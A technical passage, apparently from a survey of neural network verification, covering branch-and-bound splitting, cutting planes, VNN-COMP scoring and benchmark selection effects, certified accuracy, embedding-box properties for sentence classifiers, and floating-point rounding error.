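3. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and create two cases, one with its input at least zero and one with its input below zero.
4. Bound each case. Discard it if the bound is positive or if its conditions contradict each other, and put it on a list otherwise.
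5. Take a case from the list and return to step 3. If the list is empty, return "verified". If time or memory runs out first, the result is undecided.

The verifier can also split an input's range in half. This works well when there are few inputs, as in the collision-avoidance networks. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one barely changes the bounds. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only ReLUs.

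The same search can run inside a general-purpose optimiser. For each unstable ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, the mixed-integer formulation adds a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,\delta,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-\delta)$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $y=z$, and $\delta=0$ forces $y=0$. If $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. An optimiser starts from that relaxation and splits on $\delta$. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) derived a family of branch-and-bound methods from this formulation and showed that earlier verifiers were special cases. α,β-CROWN still uses the mixed-integer form for smaller networks.

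### Counting the cases in the paired example

The margin built from $P$ pairs in the previous section is

$$m=1+\sum_{i=1}^{P} q(s_i),\qquad q(s)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$$

The triangle relaxation subtracts 0.25 for each pair. Suppose the verifier splits pairs at $s=0$, where the second ReLU switches on. A split pair then contributes exactly 0.5 if $s\ge 0$ and at least 0 if $s<0$. After $a$ splits of the first kind and $b$ of the second, the lower bound is

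$$1+0.5a-0.25\,(P-a-b)$$

This is positive once $3a+b$ reaches $P-3$, and the verifier can then discard the case.

Let $L(m)$ be the number of final cases when $3a+b$ still has to grow by $m$ (here a whole number, not the margin). One split produces a case that needs $m-3$ more and a case that needs $m-1$ more, so

$$L(m)=L(m-1)+L(m-3),\qquad L(m)=1 \text{ for } m\le 0$$

The search starts at $m=P-3$. For 23 pairs it ends with 2,745 cases, far fewer than the 8.4 million ($2^{23}$) that splitting every pair would produce. But each extra pair multiplies the count by about 1.47, so 103 pairs give about $5\times10^{16}$ cases. At a million final cases per second, the proof would take more than 1,600 years.

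A thin margin also adds cases. If the constant is 0.01 instead of 1, the bound becomes positive only when $3a+b$ reaches $P$, and the number of cases for 23 pairs rises from 2,745 to 8,641.

The choice of which ReLU to split matters even more. If the verifier splits each pair at $s=-0.5$, where the first ReLU switches on, and recomputes the ranges, both cases now contribute at least 0, and neither gives the extra 0.5. Every branch then needs $P-3$ splits, so 23 pairs produce $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ cases.

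There is no way to know in advance which split is best, and testing every candidate would take too long. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a reinforcement-learning system to choose. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reuses the linear bounds from the first pass to quickly estimate how much each split would help. This method also covers curved functions, which are harder to split. Splitting a ReLU gives two linear pieces, but the pieces of a curved function are still curved, so their bounds stay somewhat loose in every case.

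### What "complete" means under a time limit

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, and real searches have deadlines. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition allows six hours in total for each benchmark, so a benchmark with 100 instances and equal time limits gives each instance 3.6 minutes. A verifier that settles a million final cases per second could prove the paired example up to 52 pairs in 3.6 minutes, but only up to 59 in a full hour.

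A million cases per second is fast but possible on easy networks. Results in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) imply that α,β-CROWN handled about 1.2 million cases per second on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers. The rate was about 25,000 on the collision-avoidance networks.

Memory can run out before time does, because the list of open cases grows as the search continues. For example, if a verifier stores a four-byte lower bound and a four-byte upper bound for each ReLU in a network with 10,000 ReLUs, each open case takes roughly 80 kilobytes, and a million cases take 80 gigabytes. The largest graphics card available in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can move cases to ordinary memory or store less about each one, but both slow it down.

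Some cases stay undecided because the search never starts. In the comparison by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, six of eight tools did not support the neural controller benchmark. A proof that an algorithm is complete applies only if its program can read the network and doesn't crash. The competition gives zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown", so an auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether a longer limit might help.

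Within a time limit, an incomplete search can solve more cases than a complete one. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) studies properties that compare network executions and tests SABRE, a method that splits on relations between neurons. Splitting this way makes the search incomplete, but SABRE solved 33 instances on a traffic-sign benchmark, compared with 23 and 24 for two methods that split on individual neurons. It also solved more on three of the other four benchmarks.

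### The same function with more unstable units

The paired example is artificial, so it doesn't show how much extra splitting hurts real verifiers on trained networks. Li and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* with ReluSplitter, a program that adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing the function it computes.

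Take a stable ReLU whose input $z$ always lies between 3 and 7. ReluSplitter picks a number $\tau$ inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the ReLU with three:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tau)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\tau-z)+\tau\big)$$

The two inner ReLUs always differ by $z-\tau$, so adding $\tau$ recovers $z$. But their inputs range from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. In Li and Nguyen's small example, this raises the number of unstable ReLUs from two to four, and the number of on-off patterns from 4 to 16. One inner ReLU is on exactly when the other is off (apart from the point where both are zero), so only half of the new patterns can occur, but a verifier has to derive this.

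Li and Nguyen began with instances that the verifiers could solve quickly and changed only the first ReLU layer, adding units and instability. They also built a control version of each network with the same added units but no added instability. The verifiers had three times the original time limit on both versions. The table gives the results for 41 instances on fully connected MNIST networks, with run times as multiples of the original.

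| Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | Timeouts with ReluSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 13 |

The control results show that most of the slowdown comes from instability rather than size. The medians are much lower than the means because many instances stayed trivial while a few became extremely slow. The means probably understate the effect, since a run that hits the time limit counts only up to that limit.

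The modifications had a larger effect on convolutional networks. On two benchmarks of CIFAR-10 classifiers, 55 modified instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran these with a limit of 20 minutes, ten times the limit for the originals, and only 7 were solved. By contrast, α,β-CROWN hardly slowed down on the small collision-avoidance networks.

nnenum crashed on some of the modified networks after solving both the original and the control. α,β-CROWN timed out on some controls from one convolutional benchmark, although it solved the original and the modified versions quickly, so added size can also cause timeouts. No verifier gave contradictory verdicts on versions of the same instance. Coverage therefore depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes, and a verifier's record on one network is weak evidence of how it will do on another with the same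 behaviour.

### Cutting planes

Cutting planes can remove the need for some splits. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some of the impossible points that the relaxation allows. In the paired example, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the outputs of the first and second ReLU in a pair, adding $y_1\ge y_2$ for each pair raises the lower bound on the margin to its true value of 1. The 103-pair problem then needs 103 inequalities and no splitting.

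In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which inequalities will help. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to fast bound propagation and can take them from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives them from the verifier's own search. For example, if the verifier has ruled out the case where three particular ReLUs are all on, any counterexample must have at least one of them off. The verifier can use this constraint, written $\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3\le 2$ in the mixed-integer notation, in every other branch.

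### Tightening the ranges after each split

A split also narrows the possible inputs, which can tighten the range of every unit in the network. Many verifiers do not use this information, because recomputing all the ranges takes too long. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues give an example of a network with three hidden layers where recomputing them all takes 10 seconds for each case. Their tools therefore kept using the ranges computed at the start of the search.

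In the paired example, after a split at $s=-0.5$, the case $s\ge-0.5$ should contribute at least 0. If the verifier still uses the old range of −1 to 1 for the second ReLU, the split does not improve the bound, which stays at −0.25.

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, updates the ranges more cheaply. It turns each split into a linear condition on the inputs, $g^\top x+h\le 0$. The faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the condition, and then re-evaluates saved linear bounds on it. In the three-layer example this takes 0.3 seconds. Complete clipping uses the condition directly. Suppose a unit has the linear lower bound $a^\top x+c$. For any $\beta\ge0$, adding $\beta(g^\top x+h)$ can only lower this expression at points that satisfy the condition, so its minimum over the box is still a valid bound:

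$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\Big[(a+\beta g)^\top x_0+c+\beta h-\sum_j|a_j+\beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the centre of the current box and $\epsilon_j$ is its half-width in direction $j$. The verifier can find the best $\beta$ exactly for a single condition by sorting the points where the slope changes, but when there are several it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues measured the effect of complete clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs:

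| Benchmark | Cases, before → after | Time on proved instances | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million → 5.3 million | 115 s → 84 s | 40 → 40 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million → 1.5 million | 281 s → 169 s | 138 → 139 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million → 2.1 million | 1,581 s → 2,846 s | 194 → 194 |

The number of cases fell by 96% on the first benchmark, but the time fell by only 27% because each case took longer to bound. On the third, the verifier became slower. Coverage rose by only one property across all three benchmarks, so a large reduction in cases can add almost no proofs when the verifier has few solvable properties left.

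The gain was much larger on harder control problems with a three-day time limit. On one quadrotor drone model, α,β-CROWN timed out without clipping, finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and finished in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and more than a billion cases.

For image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs, the team compared β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method without cutting planes, with two stronger versions. The last column gives the team's upper limit on the number of properties any verifier could prove.

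| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With cuts and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

β-CROWN left 92 properties open across the four benchmarks, and the strongest version proved 32 of them. Most of the remaining 60 are in CIFAR-100. On a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping halved the average time for each proof and removed nearly 45% of the cases. The share of properties proved rose from 59% to 61%, and the upper limit there was 100%.

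## What has been verified at each network size

At the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases on an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the values learned in training). It settled only 125 of 200 on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The difficulty depends much more on what the tool has to prove, and the properties checked on large networks tend to be narrow.

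### How the competition awards points

The correct verdict is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the VNN-COMP organisers count "verified" as correct unless the tool claiming a violation supplies a valid counterexample. The tool judged correct earns 10 points, and the other loses 150.

How much the penalty deters guessing depends on how often someone exposes a false proof. Suppose a tool's "verified" verdicts are wrong with probability $e$, and rivals expose each wrong one with probability $d$. The expected points per verdict are

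$$10(1-ed)-150\,ed=10-160\,ed$$

so guessing pays whenever $ed$ is below 1/16. If rivals expose every error, the tool has to be right more than 15 times in 16. If they expose one error in ten, it can be wrong 60% of the time and still gain points.

The 2025 results show how much $d$ can matter. Kaulen and colleagues scored them twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine, then allowing a tolerance of 0.000001 because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. On a benchmark using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the verifier NNV came first under the exact rule, with 190 of 200 instances verified. Under the same rule, α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on those instances. The counts total 219, so the organisers must have credited contradictory verdicts on at least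 19 instances. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and it dropped from first place to last.

One of NNV's methods uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The NNV team uses this method for larger networks and inputs, so the method probably produced the 190 verdicts, although the team does not list the benchmarks where it ran. The results table labels these verdicts only as "verified".

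SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "verified" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, 795 of these answers were scored as correct under the exact rule, but 382 of them became errors when the tolerance was applied.

The organisers changed the rule for the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* requires a counterexample to lie exactly inside the input region. If its output also violates the property exactly, it can overturn another tool's "verified" result. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its 10 points, but the other tool's result stands. Contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points only in these borderline cases.

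Competition results also depend on expert preparation. Teams choose their tools' settings, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. The 2026 competition included a tool called SuperSimple to see how far simple methods get. It runs a gradient attack, then computes CROWN bounds with and without adjusted slopes, and never splits cases. It came ninth of 13. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

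### Coverage from 13 thousand to 138 million parameters

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on 13 of the 25 benchmarks, ordered roughly by the size of the largest network in each. With the small tolerance, it had the best or joint best score on all 16 benchmarks in the main track, so its results are a fair measure of what the tools in the competition could settle. "Free inputs" are the input values that can vary within the region.

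| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Input region | Verified / violated / undecided | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 6 / 6 / 0 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Box around embedded paraphrases | 433 / 647 / 0 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight conditions | 139 / 47 / 0 | 100% |
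| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value, by 1/255 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 62.5% |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | Box around an image | 22 / 131 / 27 | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Box around an image, five radii | 0 / 43 / 2 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Box around an image | 100 / 29 / 71 | 64.5% |
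| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Box around an image | 137 / 38 / 25 | 87.5% |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Pixel ranges for a tiny movement | 94 / 5 / 1 | 99% |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Input ranges | 194 / 0 / 0 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | A fixed square | 15 / 17 / 0 | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and noise | 9 / 12 / 0 | 100% |
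| VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From one pixel value to all of them | 17 / 1 / 0 | 100% |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. The safeNLP benchmark inflates that figure, because it supplied 1,080 of the instances and the tool solved all of them. The 124 undecided instances all came from image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from MetaRoom. In the second track, made up of benchmarks that fewer than half the teams voted for, the tool settled 606 of 749 instances, or 81%. More than half of the 143 unsettled instances were on the vision transformers.

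Verifiers have improved on small networks. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

In other rows, the parameter count explains little of the difference in shares settled. The TinyImageNet network is about as large as the CIFAR-100 networks and has three times as many free inputs, yet α,β-CROWN settled a larger share of its instances. The vision transformers have less than a thirtieth of the CIFAR-100 networks' parameters, but the shares settled are nearly equal. These benchmarks differ in training, network design and selection of instances, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

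More parameters make each bounding pass slower and use more memory, but they don't necessarily create more cases to split. In VGG16, for example, nearly 90% of the parameters are in the last three layers, which contain only 8,192 of the network's roughly 13.6 million ReLUs. The number of unstable ReLUs in the region affects the search much more than the parameter count does, and it depends on the region and the training as well as the network's design.

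Time limits also vary between benchmarks. The 18 VGG16 instances share six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. The limit is 100 seconds on CIFAR-100 and 20 seconds on safeNLP.

A verifier can settle most of a benchmark without showing that the networks are safe, because counterexamples count as settled too. The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks, with accuracies of 96%, 95% and 82% on German road signs. It tests three images for each network at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. α,β-CROWN settled 43 of the 45 instances, all with counterexamples. At least seven of the nine instances at the smallest radius have counterexamples, since only two instances were left unsettled.

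### Narrower questions for larger networks

The VGG16 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528 (counting each pixel's three colours separately). When only one value can change, the network's size matters much less. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel value can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The verifier can compute the others exactly. The uncertainty spreads to a larger part of the later layers.

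Kaulen and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 properties vary every pixel, or by how much. The 17 proofs therefore show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that VGG16 is robust in the sense the smaller image benchmarks test.

The generator benchmark (cGAN) reduces the number of free inputs in another way. Each network combines a generator, which draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator, which estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary: the distance and four noise values that control the surroundings. The proof covers the pictures that this generator draws within small ranges of those inputs. The verifier cannot determine whether real camera images resemble these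 pictures.

Other benchmarks change the network so that verifiers can handle it:

- One learned database index in nn4sys originally consisted of a tree of networks, in which the first network chose which one would run next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.
- The object-detection benchmark is based on YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in a picture, but uses a much smaller main section. The network proposes five bounding boxes in each of 169 grid cells, 845 in all. The property holds if at least one of them still identifies the object, so a proof allows errors in the others.
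- In the power-grid benchmark, the early file format could not express trigonometric functions, so the proposers built the calculation of constraint violations into the network itself.

MetaRoom keeps thousands of free inputs but uses extremely small camera movements. Its networks classify indoor objects while the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The verifier receives a lower and an upper limit for each pixel during the movement. These limits also allow many pictures that no such movement could produce, so a failed proof could be due to those extra pictures.

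The broadest claims in the competition are about the smallest networks. In the cersyve benchmark, verifiers check whether a safety condition holds everywhere in a bounded state space, not just near chosen examples. This is much closer to what people usually mean by proving a controller safe, but the networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

A file format introduced in 2026 also allows properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Four of that year's benchmarks exist only in this format, and two of them use the ACAS Xu networks.

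### Transformers with simplified parts

The vision-transformer benchmark contains two networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. A vision transformer cuts each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One network has two layers and uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives four patches per image. The other has three layers and uses patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 16. Each layer has three attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. With 16 patches, a head computes 256 scores between pairs of patches. Large language models handle thousands of tokens, and so millions of pairs.

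The benchmark's proposers, the α,β-CROWN team, made the networks shallow and narrow on purpose and also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers. Layer normalisation rescales each token's list of numbers $x$ using that list's own mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta_i$$

The constants $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ come from training. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the uncertain input, so the verifier has to bound a quotient. For a list of two numbers, with $\gamma_i=1$ and $\beta_i=0$, the output is (1, −1) if the first number is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is, however small the difference. If the region allows either order, a tiny change can reverse the output. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, which smooths the jump but leaves it steep.

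The replacement, batch normalisation, uses a mean and standard deviation that were saved during training and stay fixed when the network runs, so the step is linear and needs no relaxation. A proof about the altered network does not carry over to a transformer with layer normalisation, even if both give the same predictions on test images.

α,β-CROWN verified 125 of the 200 instances. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved 83, and NeuralSAT proved 67. The region allows each pixel value to change by only 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Some networks in the generator benchmark also contain vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance there, but with only five free inputs. So even for transformers, the number and range of the free inputs can matter more than size.

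### How selecting instances changes the results

The 200 vision-transformer instances were filtered to be hard, so they are not a random sample. The proposers first removed every image for which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, then every image that a fast bounding method in the style of CROWN could already prove robust. They drew 100 instances for each network from the remaining images.

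An invented example shows how this affects the percentages. Out of 1,000 test images, the attack finds counterexamples for 400, counting misclassified images as violations, and the fast method proves 440. The remaining 160 go into the benchmark, and a stronger verifier proves 100 of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in the benchmark | 100 / 160 | 62.5% |
| Settled among all images | (400 + 440 + 100) / 1,000 | 94% |
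| Proved robust among all images | (440 + 100) / 1,000 | 54% |

The benchmark figure understates how many images the tools can settle and overstates how many are provably robust. With different filter counts, it could also understate how many are provably robust. If the attack finds only 100 counterexamples and the fast method proves 740 images robust, the benchmark figure is still 62.5%, but 84% of all images are provably robust. Converting a filtered result into a figure for the whole test set requires knowing how many images each filter removed.

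Removing the known counterexamples also makes false proofs harder to catch. No tool found a counterexample in any of the 200 vision-transformer instances in 2025, so a program that printed "verified" every time would have scored 2,000 points, while α,β-CROWN scored 1,250. The proposers warn that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. For CIFAR-100, they removed the easy proofs but kept some images with known counterexamples, around 18%, to help detect false proofs.

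The choice of networks and properties can also make results look better. The current CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps only two of the four networks used in 2022. In the power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation based on whether a simple gradient attack easily found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN then verified 58 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples for five, but the high verified share partly reflects these adjustments.

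### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy avoids these selection effects. It is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the class. Misclassified and undecided images both lower it. In the first invented example, certified accuracy is 54% and the attack fails on 60% of the images. If the verifier is sound, the true share of robust, correctly classified images is therefore between 54% and 60%.

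Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is 59.78% and 62.21% on CIFAR-10 test images for the two competition transformers. Ordinary networks for this task commonly exceed 90%. The gap is due partly to the transformers' tiny size and partly to their training for robustness. The benchmark has no ordinarily trained versions of the two networks, so it does not show how much each factor contributes.

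Training for robustness can target either attacks or bounds. Adversarial training searches for a damaging input $x'$ in the box around each training image and adjusts the weights to raise the margin there. Certified training also uses the verifier's lower bound on the margin, $\underline m(x,\epsilon)$, as part of the training goal. One of the two transformers combines both approaches by minimising

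$$\ell\big(m(x')\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(\underline m(x,\epsilon)\big),\qquad \lambda=0.01$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the margin falls. The lower bound comes from interval arithmetic, which is cheap enough to repeat at every training step.

This makes proofs easier because training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, but it can also reduce accuracy. A network may detect a faint edge by subtracting two large, nearly equal sums. Interval arithmetic gives the difference a wide range even if it hardly changes within the box, so training discourages the network from using such differences, including those that help it classify images.

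The transformer trained with the bound has the higher accuracy of the two, 62.21%, but this doesn't rule out that certified training lowers accuracy, because that transformer also has an extra layer and smaller patches. Its training radius was 1/255, half that of the other network.

The CORA benchmark compares training methods more directly. It uses one design, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, on three image sets. Each image set has one ordinarily trained network, one trained against interval bounds, and one trained with a related method that passes whole sets of inputs through the network. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 131 of the 180 instances. If the instances divide evenly, each training method accounts for 60, so at least 71 of the 120 instances on specially trained networks are violated. Training for provable robustness evidently did not make these networks robust at the radii tested.

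In 2026, the organisers added a benchmark called "challenging certified training", with 60 instances on six networks and an average time limit of six minutes per instance.

### What boxes around examples leave out

Even a certified accuracy of 100% would be a statement about boxes around the test images. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the input has 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A box of radius 8/255 has sides of length 16/255. Ten thousand such boxes, one for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, fill at most

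$$10^4\left(\frac{16}{255}\right)^{3072}\approx 1.5\times10^{-3690}$$

of the cube of all possible inputs. The true figure is smaller if boxes overlap or extend outside the cube.

Volume is a poor measure of what a proof leaves out, so this number is less damning than it looks. Most points in the cube look like coloured static that no camera would record. And in so many dimensions, even a region that let every pixel vary over half its full range would fill only about $10^{-925}$ of the cube.

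For someone using the network, the relevant quantity is the probability that a new input $X$ falls inside the verified region $R$:

$$\mu(R)=\Pr[X\in R]$$

This is the region's probability mass, which can differ enormously from its volume. If a faulty camera sends the same black frame half the time, a tiny box around that frame has almost no volume but at least half of the probability mass. A region containing only images of static can have a large volume and no probability mass.

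For ordinary photographs, boxes this small probably contain very little probability mass, because everyday changes move pixel values by more than the box's radius. If a scene becomes 5% brighter, a pixel value of 0.8 rises by 0.04, which is more than the radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). Geng and colleagues similarly found no MNIST test images inside the boxes around training images.

If the test images are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive, certified accuracy estimates the probability that the network will classify a new input correctly and that the verifier can prove the prediction stays the same throughout the box around that input. It does not identify which new inputs will meet both conditions. To find out, an operator would have to run the verifier on each input as it arrives, without knowing its true class.

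Putting a generative model in front of the classifier lets a verifier cover larger, more natural changes. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark does this for slanted handwritten digits. Its input is a fixed image and a short code that controls the distortion. The image accounts for 784 of the combined network's 792 inputs, so the code appears to have eight numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 instances, verifying 65 and finding violations in 7. Slanting a digit can change many pixel values by much more than a small box allows, so these proofs cover changes that ordinary boxes miss. They cover only the distortions that the generative model produces, which may differ from how people slant their writing.

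### From a box of embeddings to a set of sentences

Text has no natural equivalent of changing every pixel slightly, so the network to be verified in the safeNLP benchmark is a small classifier that receives each sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The sentences come from R-U-A-Robot, a collection of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and from a collection of medical queries.

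The proposers built each instance in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the positive class, such as a user asking whether the chatbot is human.
2. Produce variants that are meant to keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking the language model Vicuna for paraphrases.
3. Turn each variant into an embedding with Sentence-BERT, a transformer made for this purpose. The benchmark uses embeddings of 30 numbers.
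4. Draw the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings, and ask the verifier whether the classifier labels every point in it as positive.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances as stated, which is 100% coverage. It verified 433 and found counterexamples for 647.

A "verified" verdict guarantees the right label for the listed sentence variants, but a program could check those one at a time without a verifier. The proof adds a guarantee only for unlisted sentences whose embeddings fall inside the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside it. How often this happens depends on Sentence-BERT and on how people phrase their questions, and the proof covers neither.

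The box also contains many points that are far from every variant. If two paraphrases have embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box containing both is the unit square, which also includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). In 30 dimensions, a box drawn around two points that differ in every coordinate has $2^{30}$ corners, more than a billion, and only two of them are known embeddings.

This makes the "violated" verdicts hard to interpret. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier labels wrongly, but there may be no sentence with that embedding. The 647 violations therefore can't be counted as 647 misclassified questions, because some may lie in parts of the box that contain no real sentences.

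The box might also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, such as a question that merely mentions robots. The classifier should label it negative, but the property requires a positive label everywhere in the box, so a "verified" result would mean that the classifier mislabels that sentence.

An auditor can estimate some of these gaps by experiment, without a verifier. They could test new paraphrases, not used to draw the boxes, to see how often real wording falls inside a verified region, and sentences from the negative class to see whether the boxes also contain meanings they should exclude. Both tests concern the embedding model, which is much larger than the classifier.

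One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger language system. If a message's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter will label the message positive. The proof does not cover what the larger system does with the message.

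## Rounding error between the proof and the running network

Even when a verifier settles an instance, its proof usually applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. Most verifiers also calculate in floating point. A sound proof therefore has to allow for rounding in both the network and the verifier, as Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

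### How the order of additions changes a result

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$, but the next number it can represent is $2^{24}+2$. The exact value of $2^{24}+1$ lies halfway between the two, and the standard rule rounds it down to $2^{24}$. The order of the operations then decides the answer:

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1$$

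In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1, but the same problem appears at $2^{53}$.

Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and usually nobody specifies the order. *No Soundness in the Real World* compared eight environments that differed in software library, processor type and number of images in a batch, any of which could change the order of summation. The same image can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other images the computer processes with it.

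Rounding can break a property of even a simple function. SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, is an activation function used in some networks. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as its input rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic: the output is 0.9375 at 15, but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.000003. A real-number proof that SoftSign never decreases therefore does not hold for the 32-bit program.

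### A bound on the error of one sum

Let $u$ be the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. In a sum of $n$ products, each product goes through at most $n$ roundings, one for the multiplication and up to $n-1$ for the additions. If no intermediate number is too large or too small for the format, and $nu$ is less than 1, the total error is at most

$$\frac{nu}{1-nu}\,\sum_{j=1}^{n}|w_jx_j|$$

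This bound holds for every order of the additions. The table gives the factor in front of the sum for a unit with 4,096 inputs.

| Format | Unit roundoff $u$ | $n$ at which $nu$ reaches 1 | Factor for $n=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | $2^{-53}$ | $9\times10^{15}$ | $4.5\times10^{-13}$ |
| 32-bit | $2^{-24}$ | 16.8 million | 0.00024 |
| 16-bit (float16) | $2^{-11}$ | 2,048 | no bound ($nu=2$) |
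| 16-bit (bfloat16) | $2^{-8}$ | 256 | no bound ($nu=16$) |

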